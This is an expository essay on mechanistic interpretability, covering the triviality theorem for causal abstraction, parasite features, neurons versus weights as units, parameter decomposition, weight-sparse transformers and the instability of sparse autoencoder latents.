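4. The network is large enough to give each step of the algorithm a place in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
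5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

The theorem covers only interventions that use values arising from actual inputs, which are the ones that researchers normally test.

Suppose an algorithm for completing sentences has a variable that records whether a name occurs twice. Because activations differ for every input, a complicated enough translation can identify the sentence from them and read off the variable's correct value, say "yes". If an intervention changes this value to "no", the translation has to turn the altered description back into activations. It can be built to choose any activations that lead to the answer the algorithm would now give, and such activations exist by the third assumption. This translation is as gerrymandered as the predicate "grue", and the network need not use anything like the variable, because the translation supplies both the variable's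 value and the activations that produce the right answer.

These assumptions are fairly plausible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues show that the second almost certainly holds for a language model with random weights, if we ignore rounding. They acknowledge that the third can fail because some architectures make certain outputs impossible, though this seems rare in practice.

The researchers then trained translations of increasing complexity. On the same-or-different task, their networks had three layers of 16 neurons. With linear translations, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which earlier researchers had taken as a clue to where the network stores its judgments. With a nonlinear translation, accuracy was almost perfect in all three layers, so it no longer gave that clue. The most complex translations also reached over 80% accuracy on untrained networks with random weights.

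Results for language models were more extreme. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name, here Juana. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million weights, learned the task. Yet the nonlinear translations matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. Training made the match somewhat worse for the models with 31 million and 70 million weights, which could not do the task even after training. The largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but the most complex translation matched the algorithm to that model almost perfectly at every step, including before training.

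Linear translations gave more sensible results. For the largest model, their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own performance and was close to perfect only at the end of training. Sutter, Minder and colleagues say they can't formally justify concluding from this that the model represents the variable linearly. Linear translations also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that they too can learn part of a task. Restricting researchers to linear translations avoids the theorem only by making an assumption about how networks store information, which is one of the things they want to investigate.

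### Parasite features

Linear translations can also find features that a network does not use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a thought experiment about a model that chooses between "is" and "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. An added neuron records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the output.

Suppose the new gender neuron is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and another direction makes the verb plural when its value is positive. Both nouns are singular, so the verb direction is −0.5 for each. The activations are then (−1, −0.5) for "man" and (1, −0.5) for "woman". A researcher patches the value along (1, 1)/√2, the direction halfway between the two axes, from the sentence about the woman into the sentence about the man. This changes the value from −1.5/√2 to 0.5/√2, which adds 1 to each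 activation and gives (0, 0.5). The verb direction is now positive, so "The man next to the counter" continues with "are". Gender seems to control the verb, even though the model never uses the gender neuron, because the patch turns a difference in that neuron into a change in the verb direction. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a patched direction a parasite feature.

They also found parasite features in real models. The language model Llama-3.1-8B answers over 99% of two-digit additions correctly. Researchers had proposed that it might use a variable for carrying the one, which is needed for 27 + 64 but not for 18 + 11. If so, patching this variable from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone revealed no direction that did this reliably, but rotating the activations and then applying a linear map to just two of the resulting directions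 produced the effect.

But ablating those two directions hardly affected the model's arithmetic. Its accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random directions left it at 99.12% on average. The researchers acknowledge that self-repair could explain why the drop was so small, but they also found that the same signal about carrying could be used to change answers by amounts other than ten, which correct addition has no use for. Together, these results make it likely that the translation had joined two separate directions, one that indicates whether a sum requires carrying and one that shifts the answer.

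Grammatical number, an ordinary feature, behaved differently. Singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions where the model produced singular and plural verbs. In the parasitic cases, by contrast, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output, within the two-dimensional space that the translation had found. A right angle is a warning sign but not proof, because two directions can be at right angles and still interact in later layers.

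### Does generalisation restore the test?

Geiger and colleagues accept the triviality theorem and keep their definition of implementation. They hold that every network that meets the assumptions does carry out every algorithm for its task, in a minimal sense, but that most of these facts explain very little. If we cared only about one fixed set of inputs, they argue, complete control over the network's responses would be about all we could ask for. But we usually want to predict what a system will do with inputs we have not tried, or after further training.

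Geiger and colleagues return to the task with pairs of objects. Suppose a child solves it with shapes and faces. If she does this by judging whether the objects in each pair are the same and then comparing the judgments, she should also succeed when one pair consists of arrows pointing up or down, as long as she can tell the arrows apart. If she fails, whatever she was using did not represent sameness in general. Similarly, a translation should keep working on new inputs if it picks out something the network itself uses, but not if it acts as an elaborate lookup table. They cite work by Jing Huang and others in which causal variables located with linear translations helped to predict how models would handle altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in Turkish lira.

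The experiments by Sutter, Minder and colleagues support this reply. A nonlinear translation they trained on sentences with some names had low accuracy on sentences with different names. Geiger and colleagues also stress how hard it was to learn the translations that the theorem guarantees. In the same-or-different task, this was true for only one of the three algorithms, the one that copies the first input. Its accuracy stayed at about 50% even with the nonlinear translation. The other two reached almost perfect accuracy, so difficulty of learning is not a dependable safeguard.

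Generalisation restores something like the inference test for natural kinds. It also partly answers Franklin-Hall, because a researcher can fix her variables in advance and then find out whether they work elsewhere. But the result depends on what counts as new. The nonlinear translations did well on unseen sentences with familiar names and failed only on unfamiliar names. As with green and grue, the useful tests are those on which rival translations make different predictions, so researchers have to think of the rivals before they can choose the tests.

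A more serious problem is that parasite features can generalise. Sutter, Yao and colleagues measured their success on sums and sentences held out of training. In the thought experiment, the unused neuron records gender in every sentence, so patching the halfway direction would have the same effect on any new sentence. The gender algorithm can still be rejected, because it wrongly predicts that the unaltered model will write "the woman are". The carrying algorithm for addition can't be rejected this way, because it gives the right answer to every sum.

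So to be a kind, a feature must generalise, and the network must also use it when nobody is intervening. Geiger and colleagues come close to this second condition when they recommend looking for vehicles that are "native to how the system works", but their formal definition doesn't include it. They also hold that a good explanation depends on the goals of the people who need it, though those goals don't determine whether a feature works on a given input.

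### What different interventions can establish

Researchers can combine several kinds of evidence to check whether a network uses a feature, provided they know what each kind supports. Joshi and colleagues classify this evidence using Judea Pearl's distinction between observations, interventions and counterfactuals. An intervention, such as ablating or patching a feature across a set of prompts, shows the average effect on the model's behaviour. A counterfactual concerns a single case, such as whether a particular change would have made the model refuse a request it granted.

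An ablation's average effect can differ from its effect on a particular input, even with only two neurons. Setting neuron 1 to 0 changes the output in three of the nine states, (1, 1), (2, 0) and (2, 1), and so lowers the average output by 1/3. It lowers the output by 1 in the state (2, 0) but does nothing in (2, 2), because neuron 2 is enough to maintain the output there. A researcher who knew only the average effect or only the effect on one input could not infer the other.

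Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims about language models as largely unverifiable without carefully controlled data. That seems too pessimistic for claims about a specific change to specific activations, because a researcher can run the same prompt again with one activation altered, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. Claims such as "the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful" are harder to check, because the researcher must know which change in activations amounts to recognising harm, which is again the problem of choosing the right variable.

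Different interventions can also reveal different things. Joshi and colleagues compare features to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet would reveal the difference. Similarly, patching the directions that seemed to carry the one in Llama's additions moved the answer by ten, as patching a real carrying variable should, but ablating them showed that the model could add almost as well without them. Joshi and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers specify the quantity they want to measure, the interventions that would measure it, and the hypotheses that those interventions can't distinguish. A high interchange score is direct evidence that patching these directions changes the answer by ten, but not that the model uses them to add.

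## Are single neurons or weights the only real units?

Parasite features show that a method for finding directions can pick one that the network doesn't use. A sceptic could take this as a reason to stop looking for directions at all, since neurons and weights can be identified in a trained network without any further fitting.

### The case for neurons and weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, make this argument for weights. Researchers who study the trained weights directly don't have to ask whether their units reflect the network's computation or the extraction method. The weights also describe the calculation completely, which a selection of directions usually doesn't.

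Neurons have a further, mathematical claim to special status. Suppose a layer only multiplies and adds. It turns an input x into activations h = W₁x, and the next layer turns those into y = W₂h. Let R be any rotation and Rᵀ the rotation that undoes it. If an engineer replaces W₁ with RW₁ and W₂ with W₂Rᵀ, the output is

y = W₂Rᵀ(RW₁x) = W₂W₁x

Each neuron is now a mixture of the old neurons, but the output is the same as before for every input, so the network's behaviour could not show that the original axes were the right ones.

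Putting a ReLU between the layers changes this. The original network computes W₂ReLU(W₁x), and the rotated one computes W₂RᵀReLU(RW₁x). In general these agree only if ReLU(Rz) = R ReLU(z) for every z, which fails for any rotation that mixes neurons. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. ReLU doesn't remove the −1 this time because the rotated vector has no negative coordinates.

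In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) infer that neurons are more likely than arbitrary directions to be meaningful on their own. Any given neuron still may not be, because ReLU works the same way on a neuron that responds to many unrelated things as on one that responds only to dogs.

The argument also gives some support to counting directions as real units. If a neuron counts as real because of its role in the calculation, there is much the same reason to count the direction in the residual stream that its incoming weights pick out. Recognising only neurons would also leave the residual stream with no units, since none of its axes are special.

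### Neurons with one meaning and neurons with many

Early discoveries made single neurons look promising. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found a "sentiment neuron", whose activation tracked whether a review was positive or negative. The same year, David Bau and colleagues compared parts of image classifiers with regions of pictures that people had labelled, and found that rotating the network's axes made the match worse, as expected from the argument from special axes. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues described curve detectors, neurons in an image classifier that respond to curves at a particular angle.

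Olah's group also described neurons that seemed to respond to several unrelated things, such as cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies. They called them polysemantic, in contrast to monosemantic neurons, which respond to only one thing. If a layer stores more features than it has neurons, as the superposition hypothesis holds, some of its neurons must be polysemantic.

Polysemantic neurons are easy to misread. Gurnee and colleagues studied one in a small Pythia model that responds to "prime factors", the beginning of "International Covenant" and many other kinds of phrases. In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations came from German words beginning with "Schönhe". A researcher looking only at those 20 examples could easily have mistaken it for a detector of such words.

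The inputs that activate this neuron are a grouping like "gold or rubber", since we learn nothing about German by studying "prime factors". But whatever activates the neuron, it passes its activation on through the same outgoing weights, so a finding about that immediate effect carries over from one phrase to another, while a finding about what the neuron represents does not. A polysemantic neuron may therefore be a real part of the mechanism without being a useful unit for explaining which information the network is using.

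### Freiesleben's argument against single units

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) argues that networks probably learn some human concepts but do not hold them in individual units. He holds that part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when the concept applies, and if removing or altering it removes or changes the concept's role in the network's predictions.

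Much of the early evidence did not address the second criterion. Olah and colleagues searched for the image that activated a neuron most strongly and then judged what it looked like. Freiesleben objects that the image depends heavily on where the search starts, that people tend to see familiar concepts in ambiguous pictures, and that the image doesn't show what the neuron contributes to the output.

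He also finds Bau's results weaker than they look. Bau and colleagues scored each match between a unit and a human label by dividing the area where the unit's activity and the label overlapped by the total area that either covered. The best examples they showed scored about 30%, as two 100-pixel regions would if they shared 46 pixels. But a unit needed only 4% to count as a match, which those regions would reach by sharing just 8. Even in the network with the most matches, only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit, while "airplane" matched as many as 37 units. A follow-up study found that removing units reduced performance on particular classes by about 8% on average, though by 50% in one case.

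Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably make little difference to how well the network recognises airplanes. That doesn't follow from the average effect of removing units, because the 37 may be backups for one another. His other evidence, from Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos, avoids this problem. They found that penalising neurons during training for responding selectively to one class of image could improve a network's performance, so networks evidently don't need a dedicated neuron for each class. Encouraging selectivity made performance worse.

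This is a good argument against a neat pairing of neurons with human concepts, at least in the image classifiers that supply most of the evidence. It is a weaker argument against treating neurons as natural kinds. Freiesleben himself speculates that most concepts useful for prediction are ones humans don't use. Findings about a neuron that responds to such a concept could hold for new images, even if the neuron scored close to zero against every human label.

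### When a few neurons are enough

Gurnee, Nanda and their co-authors measured how many neurons it takes to detect a feature. Their method, sparse probing, trains a simple classifier to predict a property of the text, such as whether it is in French, from the activations of at most k neurons in a layer. If the classifier works with k = 1, a single neuron carries the information. The researchers tested over 100 properties in seven Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights.

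Single neurons represented the general context of a passage well. The researchers found neurons in the middle layers that were active almost only in French text, in patent documents or in code written in the language Go. The Go neuron is active on the word "return" in Go but not on the same word in other programming languages. Ablating such a neuron made predictions noticeably worse in its own context and left other contexts nearly unaffected, so these neurons partly meet Freiesleben's second criterion. The size of the effect varied greatly, however. Ablating one neuron raised the prediction error on French by an average of 8% in the smallest model but by only 0.2% in the largest.

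Compound words gave a different result. Many neurons in the early layers distinguished "social security" from phrases containing only one of the two words, but all of them also responded to unrelated phrases. Adding the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else. To see why this works, suppose in a simplified case that neuron A responds to "social security" and "prime factors", neuron B to "social security" and "hot dog", and neuron C to "social security" and "side effect", each with an activation of 1. The sum is 3 for "social security" and 1 for each of the others. Only one two-word phrase can end at a given word, so the other phrases never occur together and their activations can't add up to 3.

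In this example, the unit that picks out "social security" is the sum, which is a direction. Ablating neuron A would also damage the response to "prime factors", and studying A alone would be a poor guide to how the model handles "social security". But the direction involves only three neurons, so we can still describe it briefly in terms of them.

A probe may need several neurons because the feature is a combination of others, rather than because of this kind of overlap. A model might identify a living female footballer using one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for football, each of which has a clear meaning. It is also hard to prove that a neuron is monosemantic. The French neuron is also active on French names in English text, and it might respond to something so rare that no sample would reveal it. Gurnee and colleagues stress that researchers shouldn't assume a model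 uses categories that people find convenient.

### Testing weights one at a time

In ordinary networks, individual weights are weaker candidates for real units than neurons are. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested whether a short description could predict when a weight matters. They set the weight to zero, found the places in a text where this changed the model's predictions most, and had a language model write small programs to describe those places. One program checks whether the current word is "import" or "from".

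They then restored the weight only where the program predicted it would matter. If removing the weight everywhere raises the model's error by 0.0010, and restoring it in the predicted places cuts that increase to 0.0002, the program accounts for 80% of the weight's effect. To pass, a program had to account for at least 75%, and restoring the weight only in the other places had to account for no more than 25%. The program also had to apply to at most half of the text and still work on text that wasn't used to write it.

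Only 0.4% of the weights sampled from Pythia-70M passed the strictest version of this test, and 1.5% passed in another small model trained in the ordinary way on simple stories. Some weights may have failed because the programs mostly check one word and its neighbours, so they can't express a condition such as "this phrase refers to a person". But pass rates were much higher in networks with few weights, so the programs' limits probably don't fully explain the low rates.

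### Splitting the weights into components

Even if single weights are rarely meaningful, combinations of them might be. Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains the motivation: if training stores a network's mechanisms in its weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them.

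A layer with four weights shows how a component can differ from a weight. Each row gives the weights into one neuron:

| | From input 1 | From input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Neuron 2 | −1 | 3 |

We can split these weights into two components, A and B, that add up to the original table. In A, all four weights are 1. In B, they are 2 and −2 in the first row and −2 and 2 in the second. On the input (1, 1), A outputs (2, 2) and B outputs (0, 0), so we could remove B without changing the output. On (1, −1), A outputs (0, 0) and B outputs (4, −4), so we could remove A. Each component involves all four weights, but if the layer only receives multiples of these two inputs, each input uses only one component. Each weight of 3 is the sum of 1 from A and 2 from B, so ablating either one would disrupt the response to both inputs.

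*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) sets three requirements for decomposing a whole network. The components must add up to the network's weights, the network should use as few of them as possible on any one input, and each should involve as little machinery as possible. Without the last requirement, treating the entire network as one component would satisfy the other two.

The original method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, comes from *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). It works as follows:

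1. Create a set of components, each with a number for every weight in the network, and train them to add up to the network's weights.
2. Run the network on an input and estimate how much each component contributed to the output.
3. Add together only the most important components and run the network again with the result as its weights.
4. Adjust the components so that the second output matches the first, with a penalty for complicated components.

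This takes a lot of computing resources, because every component is as large as the network. The stochastic version uses much smaller components, each confined to one table of weights and written as uvᵀ, where u and v are lists of numbers. A has this form with u and v both equal to (1, 1), and B has it with u = (2, −2) and v = (1, −1). *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) interprets v as the direction a component reads from the incoming activations and u as the direction it writes to the output. The stochastic version also replaces the fixed number of active components with a trained function that estimates each component's importance for each input.

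That function gives each component an importance g between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the component by a random number m between g and 1, so that the weights become

W′ = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

A component with an importance of 1 stays as it is, and one with an importance of 0 can be wholly or partly removed. The output should hardly change, whichever values m takes.

Removing the unimportant components in every combination is a stricter test than removing them all at once. Suppose one component adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone does, so both count as important under the stricter test. This test also excludes a trick that resembles the elaborate translations in the triviality theorem. Someone could invent a separate component for every sentence in the training data, designed to give the right output for that sentence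 alone. This would work if only one component were switched on at a time, but the test also switches on components designed for other sentences, which would ruin the output.

### What parameter decomposition has found

The first two methods worked mainly on toy models, where they could recover mechanisms that researchers already knew. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a successor method to a full but small language model with four layers and 67 million weights. Besides removing components at random, their version searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage and trains the components to withstand it.

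The method used about 10,000 components, of which the model needed an average of 205 for each token. Many were easy to describe. For example, one is active on "it", another on words such as "and" and "but", and another on words for positions in time. The number of components used stayed about the same when the maximum allowed ranged from half to four times that of the main analysis, which suggests that the number isn't simply an artefact of the limit.

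Some of the components span more than one of the architecture's units. An attention layer has several heads that work separately, and researchers have usually treated each head as a unit. Bushnaq and colleagues found a pair of components that direct attention to recent tokens in several heads at once. Ablating one of the pair greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while ablating most of the comparable components had very little effect. A researcher who examined one head at a time would have found only fragments of this mechanism. So a unit supplied by the architecture may not match how computation is divided in the trained network.

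The decomposition does not yet fully account for the model. With only the important components switched on, the model's prediction error rose from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. After 20 steps of searching for damaging removals, the difference between the altered and original predictions was 0.83, on a scale where 0 means identical. After 160 steps, it was over 25. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant components must therefore matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues would like to improve this figure, but they don't think a decomposition should withstand every possible removal, because a thorough search can exploit random interference that almost never affects the model in practice.

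These results support looking for kinds in the weights, but not treating single weights as kinds. A pair of directions defines each component of a 768-by-768 table of weights, and one component can involve all 589,824 weights.

### Networks trained with few weights

Another approach is to train a network whose individual weights are easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with small language models trained on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept nearly all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, until only about 1 in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the network from spreading one feature over many neurons.

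To test whether this helped, they gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it, fixing everything outside the circuit at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar prediction error. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

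The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 parts and 9 connections. An early neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either type. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. Single neurons and weights seem to be the right units here. Some parts of the circuit, but not all, also had the same meaning across all the training data.

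The strict test of individual weights supports the same conclusion, although most of the non-zero weights failed it. In one of these models, 15% passed, and in a sparse model trained on simple stories, 9.6% did. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found separate descriptions for the nine incoming weights of a neuron that responds to numbers, including some for numbers with one, two or three digits.

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary model of similar ability, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. For a given model size, increasing sparsity also makes predictions worse. On more complex tasks, features were still spread across several neurons that also had other functions.

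### Do the same kinds exist in ordinary networks?

Natural kinds can include things people make, so the unusual training doesn't disqualify these neurons and weights. But most networks are not trained this way, and a safety team would want to know whether findings about sparse models carry over to the model it monitors.

One prediction based on a sparse model did carry over to ordinary models. Gao and colleagues worked out how a sparse model decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. The model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and a high average indicates a list inside another list. In a simplified version, two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two among 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a simple one. It did, and ordinary models of similar ability made the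 same mistake. This is impressive because nobody had trained those models to resemble the sparse one. Still, a different mechanism that also averages over the text could fail in the same way, so the ordinary models may not use the same circuit.

The researchers also trained sparse models alongside an ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. In one sparse model, they found a single channel that recorded the type of quotation mark. They changed its value from double to single and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close the text with a single mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end with a colon had a weaker effect. These results are less independent than the bracket result because the training had pushed the two models to match.

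The translation back to the ordinary model is linear, so changing one channel in the sparse model moves the ordinary model's activations along a direction, which may involve many neurons. If the two models share a feature for the type of quotation mark, it is a single channel in the sparse model and a direction in the ordinary one. Someone who thinks only single neurons and weights are real would have to accept the feature in the sparse model and reject it in the ordinary one, even though changing it has the same effect on the closing mark in both.

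## Do sparse autoencoders find kinds or create them?

In the experiment with quotation marks, researchers knew which direction to change because they had a sparse model trained alongside the ordinary one. Usually they have no such guide and must choose among the infinitely many directions in a layer. A popular method is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which supplies a large dictionary of directions called latents. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) reports that the largest SAE Anthropic trained on its model Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million latents, with labels such as "Golden Gate Bridge" and "code error". Such a list depends on what the SAE's training rewards as well as on the network, so it may not be a catalogue of the network's natural kinds.

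### More features than neurons

The case for SAEs begins with superposition, the hypothesis that a layer stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. Two neurons can store three features if activations can be negative, as they can in the residual stream. For example, features A, B and C can lie 120 degrees apart, along (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only A is active, the activations are (1, 0), and the values along A, B and C are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU neurons in the next layer can compute these values and set the negative ones to zero, which leaves A at 1 and the others at 0.

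This works equally well for B or C alone. But when A and B are both active, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the value along both A's and B's directions is 0.5 instead of 1. The network can therefore store features this way only if they are seldom active together. If the three features are independent, two or more are active together on about 3 inputs in 10,000 when each is active on 1% of inputs, and on half of inputs when each is active on half.

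Both neurons in this example are polysemantic. Neuron 1 activates at 1 for A and at −0.5 for B or C. Neither neuron corresponds to B alone, so a researcher who wants to study B has to look for its direction.

Some evidence suggests that networks add features together in this way. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) gave an image network one picture of an elephant and another of a pink ball, then added the two sets of activations. The sum closely resembled the activations for a single picture of both. They found the same pattern in further examples, but not when they added the pictures' pixels instead of the activations.

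Klindt and colleagues also set out conditions under which a method such as an SAE could recover the variables behind the data. The network must have learned its task as well as possible, the task must depend on all of those variables, and the variables must be rarely active. They acknowledge that assuming such variables exist is controversial. Their argument gives researchers a reason to try SAEs, but it doesn't show that the latents of any particular SAE are those variables.

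### What the training rewards

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns a layer's activations, x, into a list of latent activations, f, most of which are zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's activation by that latent's direction and adds up the results to give a reconstruction, x̂. In the original version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, which penalizes a dictionary for losing information in the activations. The second penalizes the total latent activity used to represent each input. The number λ sets the balance between them. Many dictionaries would do equally well if λ were zero, and every latent would stay at zero if λ were very large.

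*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) explains that researchers also fix the length of each latent's direction at 1. Otherwise, training could halve the sparsity penalty by doubling the length of every direction and halving the activations. A newer design, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latent activations on each input.

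Nothing in this objective refers to what later layers do with the activations, and that can lead to mistakes. Suppose a network represents formal style along (1, 0) and legal subject matter along (0, 1). Later layers use the first to choose longer words and the second to choose words such as "plaintiff". In the SAE's training text, the two features always occur together, each with a strength of 1, so the activations are (1, 1). An SAE could describe them in two ways:

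- With separate latents for the two features, each has an activation of 1, and the total is 2.
- With one merged latent along (1, 1)/√2, the activation is √2, or about 1.41.

Both reconstruct (1, 1) exactly, so SAE training selects for the merged latent, which has the lower penalty. Training involves no interventions, but one would show that the network uses the features separately, because adding to the first direction alone would make the words longer without introducing plaintiffs.

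A merged latent can lower the average sparsity penalty even if the features sometimes occur apart. Suppose they occur together on half the inputs and each occurs alone on a quarter. With two separate latents, the average penalty is 1.5. If the dictionary has room for a third, merged latent, the average falls to about 1.21, because the penalty on inputs with both features falls from 2 to 1.41.

The sparsity constraint in TopK SAEs also favours latents that combine features. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents, one for each colour and shape, uses two to describe a blue square. An SAE with nine latents, one for each combination, uses only one. A larger dictionary may therefore contain a latent for blue squares even when the network represents only "blue" and "square" separately.

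### The giraffe example

Lucius Bushnaq, who led the work on splitting a small language model's weights into components, makes a more general objection with a thought experiment. He imagines a model that draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers work out what the user wants and summarise it in fifty variables, such as furriness, size and length of tail. The remaining layers use only these variables to calculate which shapes to draw.

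Bushnaq expects that an SAE trained on the later layers would find latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", and that a larger one might add "fat giraffe". The labels would be accurate, and pictures that activate the same latent would really be alike. But the model draws using fifty variables rather than animal categories. If a researcher set those variables to suitable values, it would draw a unicorn, even if its training had never included one. Someone who explained the model with a list of animals would have no reason to expect this.

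In Schaffer's terms, the giraffe latent does well on similarity and badly on causality. It has some causal effect, since switching from "giraffe" to "elephant" would change the picture. But the length of the drawn tail depends on only one of the fifty variables. As an explanation of that length, "giraffe" includes details that make no difference, as "scarlet" does in Yablo's pigeon example.

Defenders of SAEs can reply that a language model, unlike the drawing model, performs a huge number of tasks but only a few at a time, so the height of an animal and the mood of a Latin verb seldom matter on the same input. Variables like these would rarely be active even if the network combined them freely within each task. An SAE that has to cover every task may also have too few latents to give each of a thousand animals its own, and represent fifty attributes instead. This is plausible, but it means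 that whether a latent stands for an animal or an attribute depends partly on the size of the dictionary, which the researcher chooses.

### Larger dictionaries

Enlarging a dictionary often causes feature splitting, in which several narrower latents replace a broad one. Leask and colleagues cite a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text. In a larger SAE, it split into three latents, one each for letters, digits and encoded plain text. Latents that split can still be treated as kinds, since kinds can be nested. Greyhounds are dogs, for example, and biologists make discoveries about both. Splitting is a problem only for minimality, because a list with both the broad and the narrow latents is redundant.

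Feature absorption is more damaging. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of one latent for words that start with L and another for the token "lion". The general latent may fail to activate on "lion" because the sparsity penalty is lower when only the "lion" latent activates. If the network represents "starts with L" and "lion" along perpendicular directions, using two latents adds 2 to the penalty, while using a single "lion" latent that points along both adds 1.41.

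Absorption can leave a latent for words that start with L, except "lion". This latent resembles grue, because a researcher who had tested it on "lamp" and "letter" could not foresee the exception. Absorption therefore counts against similarity. It could also undermine a safety monitor, because a latent for deception might stay inactive during tax fraud if a separate latent for tax fraud had absorbed that case.

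Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find what they call canonical units, which would be unique, complete and impossible to break down further. To test completeness, they moved latents one at a time from an SAE with 1,536 latents into one with 768, both trained on the same layer of GPT-2. Latents unlike any in the smaller SAE, such as one that responded to the phrase "make sure", tended to improve its reconstructions, so the smaller SAE had missed some information. Latents that closely resembled existing ones tended to make the reconstructions worse, because the SAE then represented the same information twice.

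They also trained a "meta-SAE" on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 latents. It rewrote each direction as a sum of about four others from a list of 2,304. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing.

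These results are good evidence that latents are not minimal, but weaker evidence that they are not kinds, since kinds such as protons can have parts. A network might use its Einstein latent as a unit, for example to recall his date of birth, which doesn't follow from his being a famous German scientist. The meta-SAE also explained only about 55% of the variation in the latents' directions, so the parts it found left out much of what distinguished the latents.

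### Different seeds, different latents

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the random seed. Since the network was identical, any difference between the dictionaries came from the SAEs and could not be a case of multiple realisation.

The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose looked for the one-to-one pairing that made the paired latents as similar as possible. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. A latent has one direction in the encoder, which detects it, and another in the decoder, which adds it to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose counted a latent as shared if both directions led to the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7, which means an angle of at most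 about 45 degrees. That threshold is far above chance, because two random directions in a layer of 768 neurons usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero.

The two SAEs shared only 42% of their 32,768 latents. For Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, two SAEs with about 131,000 latents shared 30%. When the researchers trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the others. Some unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well.

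Researchers have since found similar instability outside language models. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) reports that only 21% of latents recurred across three seeds in a small medical model, and advises against treating individual latents as robust biomarkers. The paper suggests the model's small size may be responsible, but Paulo and Belrose found that smaller models tended to have more shared latents. In networks that solve physics equations, *PhysSAE* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity of about 0.35 between matched latents. However, its measure of how localised the causal effects were remained stable when researchers retrained the networks with new seeds. So a general finding about a type of network can be reliable even if the individual latents are not.

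In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 to investigate which latents recur. They took a latent from one SAE and counted how many of the other 95 had a latent with a similar decoder direction. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs. About 10% were unstable, recurring in 5% or fewer. These figures look better than the earlier ones, but the two studies are not directly comparable because Gerasimov and colleagues used a different model and didn't require the encoder directions to match.

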